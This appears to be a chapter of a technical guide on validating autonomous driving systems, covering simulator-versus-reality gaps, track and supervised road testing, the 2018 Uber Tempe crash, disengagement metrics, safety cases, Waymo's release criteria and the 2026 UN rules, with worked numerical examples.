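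*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives several reasons for such disagreements. An open-loop test scores the system only in situations that a human driver got into, and it may penalise a safe path because the human chose another. It also leaves out the controller's effects. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that such tests can't measure whether a system recovers from its own mistakes.

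Open-loop scores are still useful for comparing versions of one system. Wang and colleagues cite work from Waymo in which open-loop error predicted closed-loop failures within one family of models, though not across different designs. A team could therefore use recordings to reject bad new versions early, then run the rest in closed loop.

### Simulated and physical failures

Matched tests on real vehicles are rarer. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) describes one of the most useful. The researchers built a small car with a camera and a depth sensor, plus a simulated copy of the car and its indoor tracks, and published the framework for others to use.

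They tested two driving systems. The end-to-end one steered from camera images and had learned from 50 real laps in the first room. The modular one found obstacles with the depth sensor and planned a path around them. Each had to stay on the track and avoid two fixed obstacles. On the easy course the obstacles stood on straight sections, while on the hard one they stood on and just after a bend. The second room had an unfamiliar track and background. The study included 126 driving runs in all, of which these 58 compare pure simulation with the real car:

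| System and course | Failures in simulation | Failures with the real car |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, second room | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, second room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Total | 5 of 29 | 7 of 29 |

The simulator was wrong in every row with a failure. The end-to-end system failed in simulation on a course that the real car completed every time, and the simulator missed all seven real failures. The total failure rates, 17% and 24%, are fairly close, so a team that compared only those might have accepted the simulator.

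To find the cause of the modular system's failures, Lambertenghi and colleagues gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles. The system then completed all eight runs on the hard course, both in simulation and with the real car. The earlier failures had therefore come from real sensor data, which the simulated depth sensor reproduced too cleanly. They couldn't run this check on the end-to-end system because it has no object list. When they instead inserted virtual objects into real camera images (a method covered in the next section), the end-to-end system's results matched the real ones on all three courses.

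The simulated car also turned more tightly than the real one. Its turning radius was about 0.98 m in both directions, while the real car's was 1.14 m to the right and 1.79 m to the left. The researchers suspect that the simulation had been set up using right turns only. A team calibrating its vehicle model should include turns in both directions, several speeds and hard braking.

Whether simulation makes a driving system look better or worse than it is can depend on the system and the surroundings, so a tester can't correct for the error with a fixed safety margin. Stocco (2026) concludes in a summer-school lecture, *Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, that end-to-end systems look worse in simulation than they are and modular systems look better. The results from the hard course fit that description, but in the second room the end-to-end system looked better in simulation.

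The tests used small cars indoors with stationary obstacles, and no system ran any course more than eight times. The size of the gap between simulated and real results will be different for a full-size car in traffic. Still, the failures show that simulator results can be badly misleading even when the simulator's builders have measured the track and copied the floor.

### When the same test gives different results

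A simulator may give different results for the same test from one run to the next. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study by Osikowicz and colleagues in which a third of driving scenarios in CARLA were potentially "flaky" in this way. An older study, *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), found flakiness in 1% to 5% of its own tests. The shares aren't directly comparable because they depend on the simulator and on what counts as a failure.

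*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and programs that run in parallel as possible reasons why the same simulator test gives different results when repeated. The driving system can also be responsible. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) could not fully reproduce many of the failures it found, partly because the driving system, Apollo, behaved differently from run to run. The simulator used in the study also slowed down over a long series of tests.

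Sometimes the simulated scene differs from the one the tester requested. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) notes that CARLA does not record how many of the requested pedestrians and vehicles it places. A tester who asks for 20 pedestrians may get 14 without knowing it, so the test program should count the pedestrians and vehicles at the start of each run.

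To find out whether the simulator or the driving system is causing the variation, the tester can record the steering and braking commands from one run and replay them in the simulator 20 times. If the car's path varies between replays, the simulator or its timing is causing the variation. If the path is always the same, the driving system or the traffic is the more likely source.

The 2022 researchers discarded their flaky tests, which is reasonable when building a dataset but risky in a safety test. A scenario that fails in three of ten runs should stay in the test set and get the longer test suggested earlier for inconsistent behaviour.

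The same test can pass in one simulator and fail in another. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) gives the example of a lane-keeping system on a 70 m road with three bends. The car stayed in its lane in the Udacity simulator but left it in Donkey and BeamNG.

They then searched for failing roads for three lane-keeping systems. When they searched in one simulator, on average only 47% of the failures they rechecked also occurred in both of the others in all five repeats. When they searched in two simulators at once and favoured roads on which both agreed, 70% of the failures also occurred in the third. Part of that improvement arises because a failure found in one simulator has to recur in two more, while a failure found in two has to recur in only one. If each check has a 69% chance of success, 48% of failures will pass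 two checks.

Stocco's lecture also reports that, for three lane-keeping models, two general-purpose simulators together tracked the results of a more realistic simulation of a small physical car better than either did alone. The correlations were 0.66, 0.94 and 0.59 for the combination, compared with 0.50, 0.79 and 0.54 for the better single simulator. But this comparison was still between simulations, and several simulators can share a weakness, such as unrealistically clean sensor data, and produce the same wrong result.

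### A validation procedure

A team can check a simulator against a real vehicle in seven steps. Take a team that wants to use simulation for cut-ins on dry roads in daylight, at 10 to 20 m/s:

1. **Define the use.** Finding faults for developers to investigate requires less accuracy than estimating a collision rate. The team should write down the largest error it can accept before it sees any results.
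2. **Choose matched cases.** It might pick 60 cut-ins across the range of speeds and gaps, with many near the point where the system starts to fail. It should use 40 to adjust the simulator and keep 20 for the final check.
3. **Run both versions several times.** The other car on the track will never start exactly 12 m ahead. If it started at 12.6 m, the simulation should use 12.6 m.
4. **Compare outcomes and paths.** Two runs can both end safely after very different driving, so the team should compare collisions, smallest gaps, braking and paths. Lambertenghi and colleagues used the Fréchet distance for paths, which measures how far apart two paths get when followed from start to finish in order.
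5. **Check each gap separately.** The team can feed recorded steering and braking commands into the simulated vehicle, give the driving network a real and a simulated image from the same spot, and compare how simulated and real drivers respond to the same manoeuvre.
6. **State the error.** For example, the smallest gap might be 0.5 m larger in simulation on average, and up to 1.2 m larger in the worst case. A simulated pass with a gap of 1 m could then be a collision on the road.
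7. **Limit the claim.** These tests would not support a claim about rain, motorcycles or 30 m/s.

As in the metamorphic tests, a difference in step 4 matters only if it is well outside the normal variation between repeated real runs.

The team should repeat at least part of the procedure when it retrains the driving network. The new network may respond to image details that did not affect the old one, so the simulator may no longer be accurate enough.

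### Why 95% agreement can mean very little

It is tempting to sum up the comparison as the percentage of cases in which simulation and reality gave the same result. These invented results from 1,000 matched cases show the problem:

| | Real failure | Real pass |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated failure | 10 | 10 |
| Simulated pass | 40 | 940 |

The simulator and the road results agree in 950 of 1,000 cases, or 95%. But the simulator missed 40 of the 50 real failures, and half of the failures it reported were false alarms. A program that always output "pass" would also agree with the road results 95% of the time.

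Passing a case in simulation barely lowers the chance of failure on the road here. The system fails in 4.1% of the real cases it passed in simulation (40 of 980), compared with 5% of all real cases. The simulated failure rate is 2%, so a team that relied on it would underestimate the real rate by a factor of 2.5.

A validation report should therefore give all four numbers and state what share of real failures the simulator caught. To show with 95% confidence that the simulator catches at least 90% of real failures, a team needs 29 real failures, and the simulator must reproduce all of them. If the system fails in 5% of real cases, the team would need about 580 cases to collect 29 failures, which is another reason to choose cases near the system's limit.

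If the simulator does predict real results well, the matched cases have a second use. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use paired simulated and real results to make estimates of real-world performance more precise. Suppose a team draws 200 cases at random from its planned mix and finds a failure rate of 6% in reality and 7% in simulation. It then simulates 20,000 cases from the same mix, and 5% fail. The 200 cases were evidently harder than average, so the team lowers the real estimate:

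6% − 0.8 × (7% − 5%) = 4.4%

The factor of 0.8 is an example; the team calculates the actual factor from how closely simulated and real results vary together in the matched cases. With plenty of simulated runs, the method reduces the variance of the estimate by a fraction of up to the square of the correlation between simulated and real results. NVIDIA claims reductions of up to 83% for some real-world measures with AlpaSim, which would require a correlation of about 0.91. In the table above, the correlation is 0.29, so the simulator that agreed with reality 95% of the time would reduce the variance by no more than 9%.

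## Testing on a track and on the road with a human supervisor

A team can test the real car, with its own sensors, brakes and computer, on a closed track without putting the public at risk. But each run takes time to set up, so the team may get only tens of results, compared with thousands from a simulator. Each run therefore has to match the planned case closely.

### Running a track test

Liu and colleagues took their competency test to the Mcity track with a Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving, a level 2 system. They tested its response to a car turning left across its path and to a child crossing away from a crosswalk:

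1. They fitted the Tesla and each target with RTK positioning, a form of satellite positioning that is accurate to a few centimetres. They attached nothing else to the Tesla and sent it no information.
2. They let the Tesla drive on the empty road to find its free driving speed, which was 8.94 m/s (20 mph), and calculated the test cases from that.
3. They mounted a dummy car and a dummy child on robotic platforms low enough for a real car to drive over.
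4. As the Tesla approached, a controller adjusted the platform's movement so that the planned distance and speed occurred at the same moment. That moment was the start of the test case.
5. They recorded what the Tesla did, then moved on to the next case.

Step 4 needs accurate positioning. Suppose the child dummy should enter the Tesla's path when the car is 15 m away. If the dummy starts 3 m from the path and moves at 1.5 m/s, it needs 2 seconds to get there. The car covers 17.9 m in that time at 8.94 m/s, so the dummy must set off when the car is 32.9 m away. To stop in time, the car then has to brake at 8.94² / (2 × 15) = 2.7 m/s². If the car were travelling at only 8 m/s, it would still be 16.9 m away when the dummy entered its path, and braking at 1.9 m/s² would be enough. An ordinary satellite receiver can be wrong by several metres, which would change the difficulty just as much.

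Testers should decide in advance how large a timing error they will accept. They should not discard a run just because the car slowed down when it detected the dummy starting to move, since that is the behaviour they want to measure.

The Tesla passed all ten cases, five for each competency, with at least one at each risk level. Liu and colleagues claimed only to have shown that their method works on a commercial car. If the ten cases had been independent random draws, a system that fails 26% of such cases would still have about a 5% chance of passing them all (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05), and a system that fails 45% of the cases for one competency would have about the same chance of passing all five.

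A short test can still rule out a very bad system. A system that failed as often on the track as Autoware did in simulation would have less than a 2% chance of passing five left-turn cases and about a 0.04% chance of passing five pedestrian cases. But showing a failure rate below 5% requires 59 runs without a failure. At ten minutes each, these would take about ten hours, and the light and road surface may change during that time.

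### A real car among virtual traffic

Robotic platforms are impractical for a roundabout with a dozen cars. To test in that kind of traffic, Liu and colleagues drove a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware around the empty track and surrounded the car with simulated ones. Their software copied the Lincoln's position into the simulation, where the virtual drivers responded to it, and sent the virtual cars' positions to Autoware. It also linked the track's real traffic lights to the simulation.

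Over several laps, the Lincoln had virtual crashes much like those in the fully simulated test. In one, it was crossing an intersection on green when a virtual car ran a red light. The Lincoln slowed down but still "hit" the other car, without damage or injury.

This method tests real steering, brakes and tyres, but the other drivers are still simulated. Liu and colleagues also bypassed Autoware's perception in this experiment, but their equipment can draw the virtual cars into the live camera images, as Lambertenghi and colleagues did with their small car. Testing an end-to-end system would require adding the virtual cars to the images in this way.

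If a full-size car also has lidar and radar, the tester has to insert each virtual car into the data from every sensor at the same place and time. Otherwise, the data will conflict in a way that no real car would cause. A delay of 0.1 seconds in the images also makes a virtual car moving at 15 m/s appear 1.5 m from where it should be.

### Deliberate faults

A track is also the right place for fault injection, in which testers break something on purpose to see how the car responds. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Waymo, 2020) describes requirements for the company's backup braking and steering in normal and faulted conditions. Waymo verifies these requirements partly on closed courses.

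To test how the system responds to a blocked camera, a team could fit a remote-controlled shutter over the lens and close it while the car drives at a steady speed. The team would record how long the car takes to respond, whether it stays in its lane and where it stops. A car at 15 m/s that takes 2 seconds to recognise the fault and then slows at 2 m/s² travels 30 + 56 = 86 m before it stops. The team should repeat the test on a bend and with a soft target ahead.

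A partly blocked camera can be more dangerous than a fully blocked one. Simple software can detect when a camera sends no picture, but a camera with mud over a third of its lens still sends one, and a network may drive as if the hidden part of the road were empty. Testers should cover the lens in steps, such as 10%, 30% and 60%. With an end-to-end system, they should do this for every camera, because nobody knows how much the driving depends on each one.

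### Routes, training and takeover rules

When Waymo expands to a new area, people first drive the cars manually. The system then drives with a trained operator on board who can take control. Before supervised driving begins, a team has to choose its routes, train its operators and tell them when to take over.

The routes should have the same mix of roads as the planned service, for the reasons given with the zero-failure rule. A team learns less from each repeat of the same loop. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, on an 11.2-mile route that Uber's cars had driven about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber trained them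 for it. But the software did not include crossing outside a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals. A team needs a way to turn what its operators see into requirements and test scenarios.

Uber's training lasted at least three weeks. Trainees spent time in a classroom, practised on a closed course with motorised dummies, and then drove on public roads with a mentor. They also had to pass a written test and a driving test.

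If the operator waits before taking over, the team learns more about what the system would do, but the operator has less time to prevent a crash. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* cites average takeover reaction times of 0.83 to 0.87 seconds, from studies of early Californian reports. A car at 20 m/s covers about 17 m in that time. According to some of those studies, operators would probably react more slowly as they came to trust the system. The safest rule is for the operator to take over at the first doubt, with no penalty for an unnecessary takeover.

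### How supervision failed in Tempe

On the night of the crash, the Uber car was travelling at about 45 mph with one operator on board. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds from the car's data and cabin video:

| Time before impact | Uber's software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Detected the woman and classed her as a vehicle | Looking down |
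| 5.2 to 1.5 s | Changed her class repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 1.2 s | Predicted a collision and began a one-second delay before any emergency braking | Looking down until about 1 s before impact |
| 0.2 s | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Disengaged when the operator steered | Began to steer |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't work out that she was crossing. Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried about false alarms. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. It would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

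Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking during automated driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with that braking active, assuming ideal sensors. The car avoided the woman in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber's design therefore depended on the operator to prevent the crash but did not alert her when the delay began.

Uber's operator was streaming a television show on her phone and had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

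The operator's record had shown little sign of the problem. She had completed the training, driven the route 73 times in automated mode and received a performance award. Video from the cabin camera could have revealed her phone use, but Uber rarely reviewed it. About five months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one.

The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing automation failures when failures are rare, so a better system can make supervised testing more dangerous. Suppose a system makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles and operators catch 99% of the errors. They miss one every 100,000 miles. If developers reduce the errors to one every 10,000 miles but bored operators catch only 80%, they miss one every 50,000 miles.

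### Monitoring the operator

When Uber resumed road tests in December 2018, it put two people in each car and limited the speed to 25 mph. A camera now sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. Uber limited time in that seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two, and kept each Volvo's emergency braking active. Waymo's 2020 description of its methods includes a programme to manage operator fatigue.

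Those measures date from 2018 to 2020 and may have changed, so a reviewer should ask a company for its current rules and for evidence that they work. One useful figure is the share of cabin video that somebody checks. If an operator uses a phone on 10% of shifts, checking 2 shifts out of 100 has a 19% chance of catching it, while checking 20 has an 88% chance.

A team can also test its operators directly. After two uneventful hours on a closed track, the team could make the car drift out of its lane without warning and measure how long the operator takes to respond. A test in the first five minutes would probably underestimate that response time.

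### Why miles per disengagement is a poor measure

A disengagement is a handover of control from the system to the human. For years, California required companies to report the date, location and cause of each disengagement, along with monthly mileage, according to *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021). The distance a company's cars drive between disengagements may not be a sound basis for ranking it against others.

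*Safety Challenges and Analysis of Autonomous Electric Vehicle Development* (2023) gives manufacturers' rates of between 0.0002 and 3 manual takeovers per mile, based on reports from 2014 to 2018. Some of that 15,000-fold range may reflect real differences between the systems, but how cautiously the cars are supervised and which routes they drive also have a large effect.

Suppose two companies each test for 10,000 miles. Company A drives downtown and tells its operators to take over whenever they have any doubt. They take over 50 times, and one takeover prevents a crash. Company B drives in the suburbs and tells its operators to wait. They take over twice, and both takeovers prevent a crash. B drives 5,000 miles per disengagement and A only 200, although B's operators had to prevent twice as many crashes on easier roads.

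Companies may also count different events. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes California's definition as limited to certain safety-relevant disengagements, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles says the same former requirement covered any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones.

Converting disengagements into crashes doesn't show how often automated cars would crash without an operator. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* gives California's lowest disengagement rate in 2019 as 76 per million miles, and the US crash rate for cars as 4.7 per million. If every disengagement counted as a crash, the automated cars would crash 16 times as often as human drivers. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites a study that found one accident per 178 disengagements. At that ratio, the cars would have 0.4 crashes per million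 miles, about one-eleventh the human rate.

Zhao and colleagues warn that using the disengagement rate as a safety measure also encourages companies to lower the rate instead of improving safety. The easiest way to lower it is to tell operators to wait longer before taking over, which makes the tests more dangerous.

California has now dropped the measure. Under rules announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies instead report takeovers prompted by a system failure, which the department defines as a malfunction or degradation that keeps the system from driving reliably. The change should remove many routine events from the data, but what counts as a failure in a learned system is still open to dispute. If a network steers towards a cyclist with no fault in its hardware or code, a company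 might not consider that a malfunction.

Individual disengagements are still a good source of test scenarios. In *Systematic Approach Towards Safety of the Intended Functionality*, Zhu (2025) developed software that reconstructs disengagements from the object lists recorded in Volkswagen Group's urban test drives. The software corrects errors in the recorded objects, selects the relevant ones, and deals with objects that the car missed or wrongly detected. Without these corrections, a reconstruction could leave out a pedestrian who made the operator brake but whom the car missed.

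### What would have happened without the takeover

Counterfactual simulation estimates whether a takeover prevented a crash. The team reconstructs the scene up to the takeover, then lets the driving software continue in simulation. In its study of 6.1 million miles, Waymo counted every actual contact with another road user or object, plus every takeover whose simulation ended in contact.

The other road users can't simply follow the recording after the takeover, because their recorded movements may be a response to what the operator did. The team has to assume how they would have behaved, and the assumption can decide the result. Suppose the test car starts to merge 10 m ahead of a car that is 6 m/s faster, and the operator steers back. In the simulation, the test car completes the merge at a steady speed and the other driver brakes at 4 m/s²:

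| Assumed reaction time | Gap left when braking starts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 s | 5.2 m | No contact, with 0.7 m to spare |
| 1.0 s | 4.0 m | Contact at 2.0 m/s |
| 1.5 s | 1.0 m | Contact at 5.3 m/s |

A team should therefore simulate each takeover under several assumptions about how quickly other drivers react, and report the range of results. Suppose operators take over 200 times in a million miles. If 180 takeovers end safely under every assumption, 5 end in a collision under every assumption, and 15 depend on the assumption, the estimate is 5 to 20 collisions per million miles. If the matched human rate is 10, the system could have a lower or higher collision rate than human drivers, depending on the assumption.

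For an end-to-end system, the simulator also has to generate sensor data for a path the real car never took, which introduces the errors described in the previous section. Simulating only the takeovers can miss dangerous moments that the operator didn't notice.

Sometimes the takeover causes the crash. In one earlier Uber incident, an operator took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. The team should count such a collision as a real crash and separately simulate what the software would have done.

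### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, a human drives while the software receives live sensor data and plans a path that the car does not follow. This adds little danger, so a company can run shadow mode in many cars at once and save the moments when the plan differs from what the driver does. Those moments can provide new test scenarios.

Comparing the software's plan with the driver's actions is an open-loop test, so it has the same limits as a test on recorded data. A high average rate of agreement can also hide a serious error. If the plan matches the driver's actions 99.9% of the time, it still differs for an average of 3.6 seconds per hour. The difference might be a harmless change in speed or a failure to brake for a child. The software can also agree with a driver who is making a mistake.

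Shadow mode is more useful for measuring how often an emergency braking system would brake for no reason. Suppose that over 100,000 miles the software would have braked hard 40 times when the human drove on safely and a review found no hazard. That is one false alarm every 2,500 miles. Uber could have used shadow mode to measure the false alarms that led it to delay braking. A team still has to drive the car at a soft target to find out whether the braking would prevent a collision.

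## Turning the test results into a release decision

By this stage a team has scenario scores, a list of failures, an estimated crash rate, a report on how well the simulator matches reality and a log of takeovers. To decide whether to release the system, the team uses these results as evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

### One small claim

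A safety case starts with a broad claim, such as "driverless service in this district poses no unreasonable risk", and divides it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to test. One of these might be that the system collides in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cut-ins on dry streets in daylight.

Suppose the team has simulated 30,000 cut-ins, drawn at random in the proportions found in traffic, without a collision. By the zero-failure rule, the collision rate is then below 3 / 30,000, or 1 in 10,000 cut-ins. The runs support this claim only if the sampled cut-ins match those in the district, the simulator shows a collision wherever the real car would have one, and the cars run the software that the team tested. Each condition needs separate evidence, such as driving logs for the first, matched track runs for the second and a record of the software version for the third.

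Suppose a reviewer notices that the team did all its track runs around noon, while the planned service starts at sunrise. Low sun can dazzle a camera, and the simulator does not reproduce glare. Safety engineers call a doubt like this a defeater, because the claim fails if the doubt is justified. Another 30,000 simulator runs would not resolve it. The team could repeat the track runs in low sun, or it could narrow the claim and keep the cars parked for the first hour after sunrise.

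People who designed a test are badly placed to find its defeaters (reasons its results might not support a safety claim). Favarò and colleagues give this as a reason for having a separate team write Waymo's safety case.

### Why the results don't add up to one score

These invented results all concern the same system:

| Evidence | Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
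| Scenario test | No collisions in 30,000 simulated cut-ins | A limit on collisions per cut-in | Every other situation |
| Weighted simulation | 1.5 crashes per million miles | An overall crash rate in simulated traffic | Weaknesses that the surrogate lacks |
| Simulator validation | The simulator reproduced 29 of 29 real failures | Trust in the first two results | Conditions outside the matched tests |
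| Supervised driving | 12 to 18 collisions in 3 million miles, counting those that operators probably prevented | A rate with real sensors and real traffic | The death rate |

The team can't sensibly add a rate per cut-in to a rate per mile. The two crash rates share a unit, but averaging them would be a mistake because chance is unlikely to explain the gap between them. Supervised driving gives 4 to 6 collisions per million miles, and simulation gives 1.5. If the true rate were 1.5, the chance of 12 or more collisions in 3 million miles, the low end of the supervised range, would be about 0.2%. Either the simulated traffic is too easy or the test routes were unusually hard, and the team has to find out which.

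Two results can also be misleading for the same reason. Suppose the scenario test and the weighted simulation each have a 10% chance of being misleading. If the causes were independent, the chance that both are misleading would be 1%. But if half of each 10% comes from a fault in the simulator they share, that chance is at least 5%.

A broad claim is less certain than the claims it depends on. If it depends on ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%.

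### Waymo's twelve criteria

Of the twelve release criteria that Favarò and colleagues list, six concern how the car drives:

| Driving performance | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| Collision avoidance testing | Collisions and injury risk compared with a reference driver, in conflicts that others start |
| Predicted collision risk | Crashes per million miles at each severity, compared with an adjusted human rate |
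| Impeded progress | Rates of improper stops, slow driving and strandings, compared with targets |
| Rules of the road | Scores in set scenarios, and how often the car breaks priority rules |
| Vulnerable road users | Notable events with pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Performance in situations that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |

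The other six mainly concern whether people have found and dealt with problems. The paper names four of them as process criteria. Cybersecurity and conservative severity estimates fit best here too:

| Process | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have completed the hazard analyses and reduced risks that exceed the targets |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible and how harmful an attack through each known weakness would be |
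| Verification and validation | Whether every requirement has a measurable test, and the risk from any without a pass |
| Conservative severity estimates | Whether engineers have rated each known bug by its worst plausible harm and resolved it |
| Risk management | Whether managers have reviewed risks above "very low" and met the deadlines for resolving them |
| Field safety | Whether staff monitor the fleet for new hazards and can suspend the service |

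A new release can crash less often than human drivers and still raise a concern under predicted collision risk. Suppose humans crash 3 times per million miles, the current release 1.2 times and the new one 1.6 times. The new release crashes about half as often as humans, but Waymo also looks for regressions from the current release, so reviewers would want to know what had got worse.

Impeded progress covers a robotaxi that avoids collisions by driving very little. Waymo distinguishes between stops, which the car can recover from, and strandings, where someone has to retrieve it. Waymo also looks at stops near high-speed roads and estimates how much impeded progress contributes to collisions.

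A team can more easily meet the process criteria without making the car safe. If engineers find 200 hazards and deal with all of them, their completion rate is 100% even if they overlooked another 50. Waymo partly allows for this by also assessing the breadth and depth of the analyses. An unfinished item doesn't automatically block a release. If 1,960 of 2,000 requirements have passing tests, reviewers assess the risk from each of the other 40 and send any rated above "very low" to risk management.

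Some events count under several criteria. A near miss with a cyclist could affect the predicted crash rate, the review of vulnerable road users and the list of open risks. The review of vulnerable road users draws on all the other criteria by design, so good results on the twelve criteria are not independent reasons to release.

### Three tiers of approval

Each method has an owner, who proposes its target and writes a report on the release. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. A Safety Board then makes the decision and is accountable for it. The same three tiers set the targets before each evaluation cycle, which makes it harder to move a target after seeing a disappointing result.

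The board can approve a release with limits, such as a smaller fleet or fewer miles in one city. It weighs the twelve reports together without a formula, which Favarò and colleagues call "qualitative aggregation" of risk. No criterion formally outranks the others. One failing indicator seldom decides the outcome, although single events have blocked whole deployments.

Take an invented release with these results:

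| Measure | Result | Target | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted crashes per million miles | 1.6 | 2.0 or fewer | Yes |
| Collisions with pedestrians stepping out, in 400 scenarios | 37 | 30 or fewer | No |
| Strandings per 100,000 miles | 12 | 10 or fewer | No |
| Known bugs not yet assessed | 0 | 0 | Yes |

Using the same reports, one board could justify holding this release until the pedestrian result improves, and another could justify approving it because 37 could be due to chance and the overall crash rate is good.

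The board should have some room for judgement, because blocking a release after any failure would reject most good systems, as the calculation for 35 scenario groups showed. But a board under pressure to launch can excuse almost any single result. The best protection is to write down, before testing, which failures will block the release regardless of the other results. The board should then give a written reason for every other target it waives. In this example, a sensible rule would let the board waive the stranding target but require more runs of the pedestrian scenarios.

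Favarò and colleagues say targets haven't been published because industry and regulators must first agree on which measures could combine the remaining risks. That is a fair reason not to propose an industry-wide minimum, but it doesn't explain why a company can't disclose the numbers it already uses. Waymo's 2022 paper on collision avoidance states that the system had to match its reference driver in every group, while the 2025 paper says only that minimum scores vary between groups.

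### What other developers publish

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* says the industry has no consensus on how to build the case for deployment. Favarò and colleagues report that Aurora has published the structure and topics of its safety case and that Gatik has published a framework for assessing its own.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, released its framework in August 2026, soon after it won federal permission to charge for rides. InsideEVs' *Here's How Zoox's Robotaxi Safety Testing Will Work* describes three parts covering hardware, software and operations. These correspond roughly to the architectural, behavioural and operational layers Waymo uses for its criteria. Zoox emphasises tracing each failure to its root cause and fixing it systematically. That is a good aim for a faulty sensor or a bad maintenance routine, but it is harder to achieve for a network that changes with every retraining.

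InsideEVs could not say whether Zoox would share its test results. Without results, an outsider can learn from a framework which subjects a company considers, but not how well its cars perform.

### UL 4600 and ISO 34502

UL 4600, a voluntary standard from the safety organisation UL, lists the topics that a developer has to address in the safety case. It calls for independent assessment but sets no maximum crash rate or minimum number of test miles. A developer can therefore satisfy it with a well-supported argument for a safety target that a reader considers too low.

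ISO 34502 covers scenario testing on motorways and similar roads. It describes how to identify reasonably foreseeable critical situations and check that the system avoids the collisions a competent and careful driver could prevent. The test results could serve as evidence in a safety case that follows UL 4600.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted two closely related texts under different treaties, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Countries that apply Regulation 185 approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that, under the global regulation's treaty, each country has to start its own process to adopt all or part of the text.

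Regulation 185 will take effect at about the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. An official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives them six months to do so. UN News reported in June that the rules would take effect in about a month, which was too early for Regulation 185. The number 185 replaced a placeholder in the final version, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*.

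The rules have four main parts:

- **Safety management.** The manufacturer needs an audited system for managing safety throughout the life of the ADS.
- **Testing.** It has to provide evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and show that its test environments are credible.
- **Safety case.** It has to argue from that evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk.
- **Monitoring.** After launch it has to track performance and report significant safety events.

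The draft global regulation on automated vehicles relies more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to Japan's representative, who co-chaired the group that drafted it. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, notes that it sets no single performance threshold. The EU had already moved in this direction with its 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, which adds documentation and safety management to performance tests because the systems are so complex.

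Much therefore depends on how closely an authority questions the manufacturer. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) says regulators will audit the manufacturer's scenario analysis to check that it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a late amendment to the global regulation requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. This documentation should include limitations like the one in the experiment with small indoor cars, where the simulated depth sensor gave unrealistically clean data.

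The system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but manufacturers have a lot of freedom in applying that standard. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a draft that requires each manufacturer to explain its own approach and treats no approach as better than another. One company might compare its system with a reference driver, while another might define the behaviour it expects. The choice of approach can change the result considerably, as it did in the CARS experiment on generated collisions.

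An authority also needs to check what the manufacturer's scenarios leave out. During the drafting, a representative of Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users. The experts noted that the text already lists animal behaviours in as much detail as pedestrian behaviours, and some questioned whether a car should have to respond to insects. They postponed a decision on the proposal.

Under mutual recognition, a careless assessment in one country could affect roads in many others. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK's representative told Switzerland that a section on the powers of approval authorities would apply only to the authority granting the approval, not to countries that receive the approved vehicle. The drafting group also plans at least two rounds of amendments to the rules.

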